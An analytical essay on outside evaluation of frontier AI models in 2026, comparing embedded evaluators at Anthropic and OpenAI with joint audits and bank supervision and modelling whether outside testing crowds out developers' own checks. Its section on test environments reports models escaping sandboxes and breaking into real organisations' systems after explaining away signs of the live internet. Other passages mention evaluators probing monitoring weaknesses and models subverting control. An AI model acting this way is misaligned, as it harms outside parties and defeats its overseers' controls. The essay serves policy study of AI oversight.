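Redactions can still remove most of what readers need to check a conclusion. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had a broader right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the risk. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. But it also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Without seeing the evidence, outsiders cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

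Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Auditors likewise take fees from the companies they check.

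OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to subvert human control, whether training encourages this, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.
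- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It also plans to assess OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also quotes Apollo's publishing restrictions, under which Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

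These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also describes the organisation's access as not comparable to an employee's.

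None of these evaluators has announced any power to delay a release. They can warn the company and, within limits, the public. Transluce can also take complaints to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's unredacted report.

### Governments and the decision to release

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside a government department. Taxpayers fund it, and developers give it unusual access, including to models with their safeguards switched off. It publishes many of its results, but it is not a regulator and cannot block a release.

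The American government has more power but has disclosed less about how it uses that power. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and said it imposed no licensing requirement. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell how much the government's own tests influence such decisions.

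The European Commission's powers are clearer. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But The Next Web also reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers tests inside a company. If they are right, the Commission's powers are weakest at the stage that worries Apollo most.

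In ordinary cases the developer still makes the decision. A government can overrule it, but an outside evaluator can only hope to persuade it.

### Who tested GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, one day after it announced the four embedded assessments, so the assessments came too late to inform the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The table lists some of the card's tests and two that outsiders published separately.

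| Risk | Tester | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | OpenAI | Predicting the results of experiments, and inventing new methods in computational biology |
| Biology | Sequitur Research | Carrying out laboratory work in a simulation |
| Biology | SecureBio | Capabilities relevant to misuse, and whether safeguards worked |
| Cybersecurity | OpenAI | Whether the model reached the company's "Critical" threshold |
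| Cybersecurity | UK AISI | Breaking into a realistic company network, with safeguards disabled |
| AI self-improvement | OpenAI | Whether the model reached the company's "High" threshold |

At least three parties tested the model on biology, but their tests mostly measured different things. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's tests, in which the model had to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. Sequitur asked the model to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulation. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other, so neither is a check on the other, even though both appear under the same heading.

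In the clearest case of one party catching what another had missed, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found a gap in OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI uses two layers of protection. The model should refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers should block them. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the organisation received access on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. With the classifiers switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests about evading screening. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

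This is good evidence that an outside test led to a repair, but weaker evidence that the fault would otherwise have reached the public, because OpenAI might have found it in its own later testing. The versions with full safeguards also refused the requests throughout, so the fault would have mattered only if someone had got past the classifiers. SecureBio had 18 days from first access to final report, and only a week with the updated version.

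OpenAI and AISI both tested the model for cybersecurity, but AISI's result was not public at the release. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared on 1 December, two weeks later. AISI had built a practice network without planting any route into it, and both models found a way through. This is a hard test of capability, but because AISI disabled the safeguards, it does not measure how well OpenAI protects the public version.

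OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers an earlier model, shows more overlap between outside testers. UK AISI and Apollo both have sections on alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI also tested alignment, and the two outside evaluations take up roughly two of the 23 or so pages in its chapter on the subject. Page counts are a poor measure of effort, but someone who reads only the card learns far more about OpenAI's tests than about the outside ones.

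### A comparison with joint audits

| | French joint audit | AI testing in 2026 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common opinion | Both firms sign one report | Each party reports separately | Less free-riding, but nobody vouches for the whole |
| Overlapping scope | Both firms are responsible for all the accounts | Some overlap, as in biology and alignment | Free-riding where scopes overlap, gaps where they don't |
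| Cross-review | Compulsory, before the firms report | Outsiders review some of the developers' work, often later | Gaps, because errors can survive until after release |
| Known split of work | Regulator can check hours and fees | Subjects often public, hours mostly undisclosed | Outsiders cannot tell free-riding from specialisation |
| Shared loss | Injured parties may collect everything from either firm | No announced liability for evaluators | Damages give evaluators no reason to work harder |
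| Duty to report | The law requires a report | Mostly a right to publish, subject to redaction | Gaps in what the public learns |

Testers have the most obvious opportunity to free-ride when their work overlaps, for example when OpenAI and SecureBio both test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. That does not mean developers actually cut back their own tests. Evaluators are less tempted to free-ride when they report separately, because one that misses a fault may look careless if another publishes it. Kofman and Lawarrée's scheme for supervisors also relied on comparing reports. But the comparison works only if evaluators test the same thing and can publish what they find.

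Where scopes don't overlap, gaps are the larger danger. OpenAI's four embedded assessments concentrate on alignment and monitoring, and Apollo and METR may cover some of the same ground. The four assessments don't give anyone months inside the company to examine biological risks, for which SecureBio had less than three weeks. As with the American grants in the 1970s, a fault can go unnoticed even when each party does its own job well, because no one looks after the whole.

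If each evaluator finds half the faults in an area and their errors are independent, a second evaluator finds only half as many new faults as the first. With a fixed number of evaluators, it is therefore better to assign the next one to an unexamined area, unless the first area has more than twice as many faults or its faults do more than twice as much harm. A second evaluator in the same area can still guard against collusion.

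Some cross-review already takes place. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are safe enough. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of part of the February report, and said it expected Anthropic to change the public version accordingly. Such records show what a review achieved, and researchers lack comparable records for joint audits. The timing is less satisfactory than in France, because the reviews appeared months after the reports. According to METR's list of publications, its review of the February report appeared in May, and its reviews of the August report appeared in October and November.

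OpenAI has asked outsiders to review its methods for tests that are too large for them to repeat. It did this for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to some recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. Reviewing methods avoids duplicated work, but the reviewers depend on the developer to run the experiments properly. The review also goes in only one direction, and there is little sign that evaluators review each other's tests.

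Measuring free-riding requires records of how much effort each monitor makes, and these are patchy. Apollo's pilot will take six people four months. METR has disclosed that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Developers don't publish comparable figures for the hours their own staff spend on each risk. Outsiders therefore have even less evidence of how the work is divided than the researchers who studied joint audits, who had to infer it from the fees.

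### The call for several evaluators

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for outside testing, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks every leading developer to embed several organisations with expertise in different risks. It also asks developers to let evaluators disclose disagreements with each other or with the company's employees.

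These two requests can conflict. Evaluators who each examine a different risk will rarely disagree, so disagreements between them become informative only if developers also accept some overlap. If two evaluators examined the same risk separately and published their conclusions side by side, the public could see whether they had found the same faults. That would address both free-riding and overlapping errors better than one agreed report would, though it would duplicate some work.

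The letter's signatories include people from Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which could gain work if developers agreed to its requests. But many other signatories have no obvious stake of that kind, and the letter also asks for restrictions on evaluators, such as a ban on payments that depend on their findings.

### Doubts about independence

Several critics think the evaluators are too close to the companies to act as a check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

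METR says it relies mainly on donations, has not accepted money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, although it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. Its funders include the UK AISI, and it has a contract with the European AI Office. These arrangements make METR less dependent on developers, but they also make government testers and outside evaluators less separate than they look, so their errors may be correlated.

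*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the forum's standard for evaluators, AEF-1. The standard covers staff who work for the company during the evaluation, but not those who have just left it or are about to join. One evaluator on METR's November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist still recorded no conflict on that point. The standard also does not bar a company from controlling an evaluator that assesses its competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works with OpenAI. The standard would require only disclosure of the stake, though Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

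His most serious objection is that evaluators need the company's permission to come back. Transluce has agreed with OpenAI to follow its six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not yet settled the terms, so Transluce will be writing its first report while it negotiates access for the second. French auditors' six-year terms give them some protection from this kind of pressure. In its letter, the forum asks for secure funding and protection from retaliation for similar reasons, but a developer can still decline to renew an evaluator's access.

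### Who answers for a missed danger

When it announced the Accenture partnership, Anthropic wrote that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. European law takes the same approach and imposes its fines on the developer. The evaluators' announced terms contain nothing like a joint auditor's liability. Transluce's terms cover access, payment, staffing, disputes and publication, and the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 cover publication and confidentiality. None of them covers who pays if an evaluator misses a danger. In its letter, the forum raises a different legal risk and asks for protection against lawsuits by companies that dislike an evaluator's findings.

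In the example with a fault worth 100, a monitor that bears none of the loss does no checking. SecureBio and METR do check, so something other than damages must motivate them, such as their mission or reputation. Reputation seems to have kept some loan arrangers careful after they sold their share of the loan, but lenders eventually learn which loans went bad. When OpenAI bars an evaluator from publishing results on internal-only models, the public may never learn what the evaluator found or missed.

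## Whether outside testing reduces developers' own checks

Outside evaluators can find dangers that a developer missed, but some of the benefit is lost if the developer tests less because of them. Economists call this crowding out. The developer's incentive to test less depends on how much an outsider's discovery harms it, compared with a fault that nobody finds.

### The cost of an outsider's discovery

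The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose an AI model has a fault, which the developer finds with probability *p* by spending 100*p*² on tests. If nobody finds it, the developer eventually loses *D* in fines, lawsuits and customers. If an outsider catches it, the developer repairs it but loses *F* through a delayed release or bad publicity. Outsiders catch a share *q* of what the developer misses. The developer therefore minimises

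(1 − *p*)[(1 − *q*)*D* + *qF*] + 100*p*².

The part in square brackets is what the developer saves by finding the fault itself. Without outside testing, the developer would save *D*. Outside testing therefore raises the developer's effort only if *F* is larger than *D*. The table assumes that *D* is 100.

| Outside testing | Found by developer | Found in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
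| Catches half of what is missed, *F* = 20 | 30% | 65% |
| Catches half of what is missed, *F* = 100 | 50% | 75% |
| Catches half of what is missed, *F* = 150 | 62.5% | 81% |

With *F* at 20, the developer cuts its own detection rate by 20 percentage points, but the total still rises by 15 points. A weak outside test, which catches a tenth of what the developer misses, raises the total only from 50 to 51.4 percent. The total would reach 55 percent if the developer kept up its effort. If the cost of testing rises with the power 1.5 instead of the square, the same weak test lowers the total from 44.4 to 43.9 percent.

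A private warning before release probably does a developer little harm, because the developer can repair the fault quietly. A public report after release does more. *F* can exceed *D*, even though an undetected fault might end in disaster, because *D* includes only the developer's own losses. If most of the harm falls on other people, *D* might be 40. With *F* at 60, the prospect of outside discovery would then raise the developer's detection rate from 20 to 25 percent. An evaluator's right to publish can therefore affect how hard the developer tests, as well as what the public learns.

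### Bank auditors and government supervisors

Private auditors and government supervisors have long examined the same banks, which makes banks a good place to look for crowding out. In a 2017 working paper, *Do Bank Regulation and Supervision Displace Bank Auditing?*, Ghosh, Jarva and Ryan proposed that supervision substitutes for auditing and gives auditors a reason to do less. The published version, *Bank Regulation/Supervision and Bank Auditing* (2025), compares American banks with similar non-bank financial firms. Banks had better internal controls and more reliable accounts. Their auditors also charged less, which Ghosh and colleagues interpret as a sign of less effort.

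Auditors may put in less effort at banks because supervisors have made banks keep better books, not because they rely on supervisors to catch what they miss. Suppose a bank's accounts have a 60 percent chance of containing a fault that a similar firm's accounts are certain to contain. An auditor who would lose 100 by missing the fault chooses a thoroughness of 0.3 at the bank and 0.5 at the other firm. This is the same drop as in the table, and it occurs even if no supervisor will look at the accounts afterwards. Fees are also an imperfect measure of effort, and banks differ from other financial firms in more than supervision.

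*The Value of Regulators as Monitors* avoids part of this difficulty by studying a change that banks did not expect. The US Federal Reserve reduced the reporting it required from small bank holding companies (companies that own banks), and these companies then spent more on private audits and internal controls. This is better evidence that public and private monitoring can replace each other, because the same companies changed their behaviour after the rule changed. But the replacement was incomplete, as the companies' market value fell sharply and their managers seem to have manipulated profits more.

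By contrast, Balakrishnan, De George and colleagues (2020) found that audit fees rose under another kind of public oversight, rules that require auditors to report to bank regulators. They also found that this reporting made banks less risky, by measures such as unpaid loans and the interest rates banks had to pay, and made supervision more effective. The higher fees suggest that auditors did more work, although they may also have charged for the risk of a dispute with the regulator. Similarly, Ivanov and Wang found that lead banks monitored borrowers more when examiners were due to review their loans.

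These results are compatible if private monitors respond to what the public monitor examines. A supervisor who checks a bank's books does some of the auditor's job, whereas a regulator who reads the auditor's findings can see whether the auditor did that job well. In the illustration, this review of the auditor's work raises *F*, because a missed fault reflects on the auditor once the regulator notices it. None of these studies measured *F*, so this explanation is a guess.

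### Two Canadian bank failures

The Canadian Commercial Bank in Edmonton and the Northland Bank in Calgary failed in September 1985. Each had two auditors, as Canadian banking law then required, and a federal official, the Inspector General of Banks, supervised both banks. The Bank of Canada (2010) puts their assets in mid-1985 at $2.7 billion and $1.4 billion, or about three quarters of one percent of the banking system.

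The government appointed Willard Estey, a Supreme Court judge, to investigate. *Rapport de la Commission d'enquête sur la faillite de la Banque commerciale* (Estey, 1986) described two banks that had grown quickly during an economic boom in western Canada. They lent large sums to relatively few borrowers, many of them in property and energy, and relied on money-market deposits, which proved risky for banks so dependent on one region.

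Before it failed, Canadian Commercial had moved some of its problem loans to an agency in Los Angeles that the US Federal Reserve supervised. According to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*, the Federal Reserve issued a report in February 1985 that classed $108 million of loans, mostly to energy companies, as doubtful or substandard. The Gazette's *Banking moguls made Northland fail* (1986) reported from the inquiry's hearings that Northland's management, auditors and regulators were all still giving optimistic assurances a few months before that bank failed. Northland's chairman, Robert Willson, blamed the Inspector General and the Bank of Canada, and told Estey that the bank had not failed by itself.

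Estey found no major gap in the system of bank supervision and no sign of dishonesty. But he found serious failings in how management, directors, auditors and regulators had all performed, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Estey Commission*. The banks therefore failed even though several parties had the job of checking them.

Free-riding would look like this from outside, with each auditor counting on the other and both counting on the inspector. However, Estey's report also contains evidence for two other explanations. One is that inspectors had too many banks to check. About 60 new ones opened between 1980 and 1982 under a new banking law that made no provision for more inspectors. The other is that the monitors came from a small profession and may well have misjudged doubtful loans in similar ways. When Estey looked for an expert to help him, every bank auditor still in practice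 had ties to a firm that worked for one of the country's banks, so he hired a retired one.

Identifying free-riding would require knowing whether the auditors examined loans less carefully because a second firm and an inspector were also involved. Comparing the two failed banks with other Canadian banks can't show this, because those banks also had two auditors and the same inspector. The failures show that three outside monitors can all be wrong about the same bank, but not that one or two would have done better.

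### What companies did with outside findings

Outsiders find faults that AI developers have missed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in March 2026 when it examined how Anthropic monitors AI agents inside the company. How such discoveries affect a developer's own testing depends partly on whether the developer acts on them.

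In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had acted on outside findings. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a possible safety hazard by the standards of the companies' own safety frameworks. The researchers classed 179 as significant risks. For 154 of those, or 86 percent, they found no specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company had publicly attributed to the finding.

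Governments also made little visible use of the findings. Casper and colleagues found some effect on policy in 40 of the 211 cases, but only one of those involved binding action.

The 86 percent figure is an upper estimate of how often companies did nothing, because a company may repair a fault without saying so, or announce the repair without crediting the outsider. Companies have reasons to stay quiet, since describing a new safeguard may help people get around it. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, they would have responded to 57 percent of the significant risks rather than 14 percent.

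In the earlier illustration, outside testing crowds out the developer's own tests only if the developer repairs what outsiders find. If it ignores a finding, the fault remains and can still cost it *D*. Suppose outsiders catch half the faults that the developer misses, the developer repairs only 14 percent of the faults they catch, and each repair costs it 20. Outside testing then lowers the developer's own detection rate only from 50 to 47 percent, but it barely raises the share of faults that somebody finds and repairs, from 50 to 51 percent.

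The study covers what companies did after receiving a finding, not how much they tested beforehand. Its results are evidence that finding a problem does not reliably lead to fixing it, which can make outside testing ineffective even when nobody free-rides.

### Who checked the test environments

The failures that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened during testing. The company regularly measures how well its Claude models can hack. In one common exercise, a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. An outside partner, Irregular, built the environments that Anthropic uses for some of these exercises.

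In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during such exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the machines in Irregular's environments were online. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and wrote that neither had known about the connection.

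Either company could have discovered the problem. Anthropic listed several precautions that might have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the exercise, and reading the records more thoroughly afterwards. Because one careful check by either company might have been enough, the situation is close to the best-shot case, in which theory predicts that one party will leave the job to the other.

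The failure doesn't prove that either party did so. Two companies that are both working hard can still misunderstand each other about how the environment is supposed to be set up. It is unclear from Anthropic's account which company had agreed to verify the connection, but Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

Some details fit the idea that Anthropic relied too much on its partner. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, the company acknowledged that it had depended largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its large effort since April to strengthen its own security had not covered evaluations, "above all" those run by third parties.

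Other details fit a more general neglect of test environments. When Anthropic examined recent tests in its own environments, it also found configuration errors that models had used, although none had led to a break-in elsewhere. For most evaluations, it had only run automated reviews on a sample of the records afterward. If Anthropic was careless about its own environments too, the presence of a partner can't be the whole explanation. To judge how much the partner mattered, one would need to know how thoroughly Anthropic checked its own environments and those involving a partner before July, and it has not published such a comparison.

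The events that followed are better evidence that outside scrutiny can increase a developer's effort. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents. In August, while assembling records for METR to examine, it found a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic reported in September that it had then extended the search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe.

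Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' behaviour. By September it had concluded that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had acted recklessly. Anthropic might have reached this view without METR, and a developer under public pressure will check more anyway. But it discovered the missed records because it had to hand them to an outsider.

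Anthropic has since asked organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, and to monitor the model as it works. It also asked them to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision. These rules make it clearer who should check, much as naming a reviewer did at Meta. They could still encourage Anthropic to rely on its partners' checks, so its promise to check those partners more rigorously matters.

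### Developers' testing before and after outside access

Public data are too limited to show whether outside access changes how much developers test. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that developers did 68 percent of them. Developers clearly haven't handed over most of the work, but the figures combine many models into one snapshot and count a quick test the same as a month of work.

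The closest thing to a record over time is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers scored 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 183 later sources, mostly by outsiders, on how much detail they gave about seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Scores ranged from 0 for nothing to 3 for a full account. Developers' reports averaged 0.72 and outside evaluations 2.62.

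Developers also reported less on some subjects over time. Meta's early language models came with detailed evaluations of bias, but its most recent release in the study mentioned bias only vaguely. The average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later.

The details of this decline suggest causes other than crowding out, although crowding out would produce a similar decline. Environmental reporting fell especially sharply, but outsiders can't easily replace it because they depend on developers for much of the underlying data. Outsiders did the most work on sensitive content, such as toxic language, and developers covered this subject better than most others. If outside work were displacing developers' work, developers would probably do least where outsiders did most. However, both groups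 may concentrate on what the public cares about, which could hide some displacement.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed developers, who gave reasons unrelated to outside testing. One said bias was not a priority in the current political climate, and another said companies avoided environmental figures that would make them look bad. A third reason was the lack of good methods for measuring some of these effects. The interviewees may not have known or admitted all their reasons.

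The study measures what developers published, so a company could have tested as much as before and disclosed less. It also cannot show whether outside work increased before developers' reporting fell, because the researchers searched for outside papers only from 2024 onward, and environmental reporting had begun to fall in late 2023.

The companies present outside testing as an addition to their own checks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes it as a way to confirm internal assessments and supplement the developer's expertise. This is a statement of intent, and its members would be unlikely to announce plans to test less.

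For AI, the direct evidence that outside testing leads developers to do more checking of their own is mainly Anthropic's search for records, a single case in unusual circumstances. The decline in social-impact reporting is weak evidence that outside testing crowds out developers' checks, because the developers' explanations and the pattern across subjects both suggest other causes. The bank studies show that monitors can respond in either direction, but not which response to expect from a company testing its own product.

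### A study that could separate the explanations

The simplest study would use developers' internal records to compare staff hours and computing time before and after outsiders gained access, both for the risks outsiders examined and for those they did not. Suppose a developer's monthly hours on alignment testing rise from 1,000 to 1,200 after an outside evaluator arrives, while its hours on biology, which outsiders do not examine, rise from 1,000 to 1,300. The increase for alignment is 100 hours less than one would expect from biology. A before-and-after comparison of alignment alone would miss this possible crowding out.

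OpenAI's embedded assessments, which concentrate on alignment and monitoring, would allow such a comparison. But the incidents of summer 2026 gave the company a strong reason to work on alignment whether or not outside assessors came. If the incidents prompted both the assessments and extra work by the company, the comparison would understate any crowding out.

Random assignment would solve this. A developer could divide its tests into many separate tasks, each covering a different safeguard or capability, and plant known faults in them. It would randomly assign the tasks to three groups and tell its staff which group each task was in. No outsider would test the first group. An outsider would test the second and report privately to the developer. An outsider would also test the third and publish anything the developer had missed. Researchers would record the hours staff spent and the faults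 they found before any outsider reported.

Crowding out would appear as less effort in the group with private reports than in the group with no outside test. If the developer worked harder when the outsider would publish, that would support the explanation based on *F*. Overload or a change in the company's priorities should affect all three groups equally. The researchers would also have to compare total hours with those in a period without the experiment, to check that staff had not just moved effort from one group to another.

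The study need not be large if the effects are as big as in the illustration. Detecting a fall from 50 to 30 percent in the share of faults that staff find, with 80 percent power, would take about 90 independent faults in each group. Detecting a rise from 50 to 62.5 percent would take about 240. The main difficulty is that staff would know the faults were planted and that missing one would do no harm. The developer would have to attach real consequences to published misses, for example by delaying a release until it had investigated each one. Otherwise *F* would be close to zero in both groups with outside tests, and the experiment could not show whether publication makes a difference.
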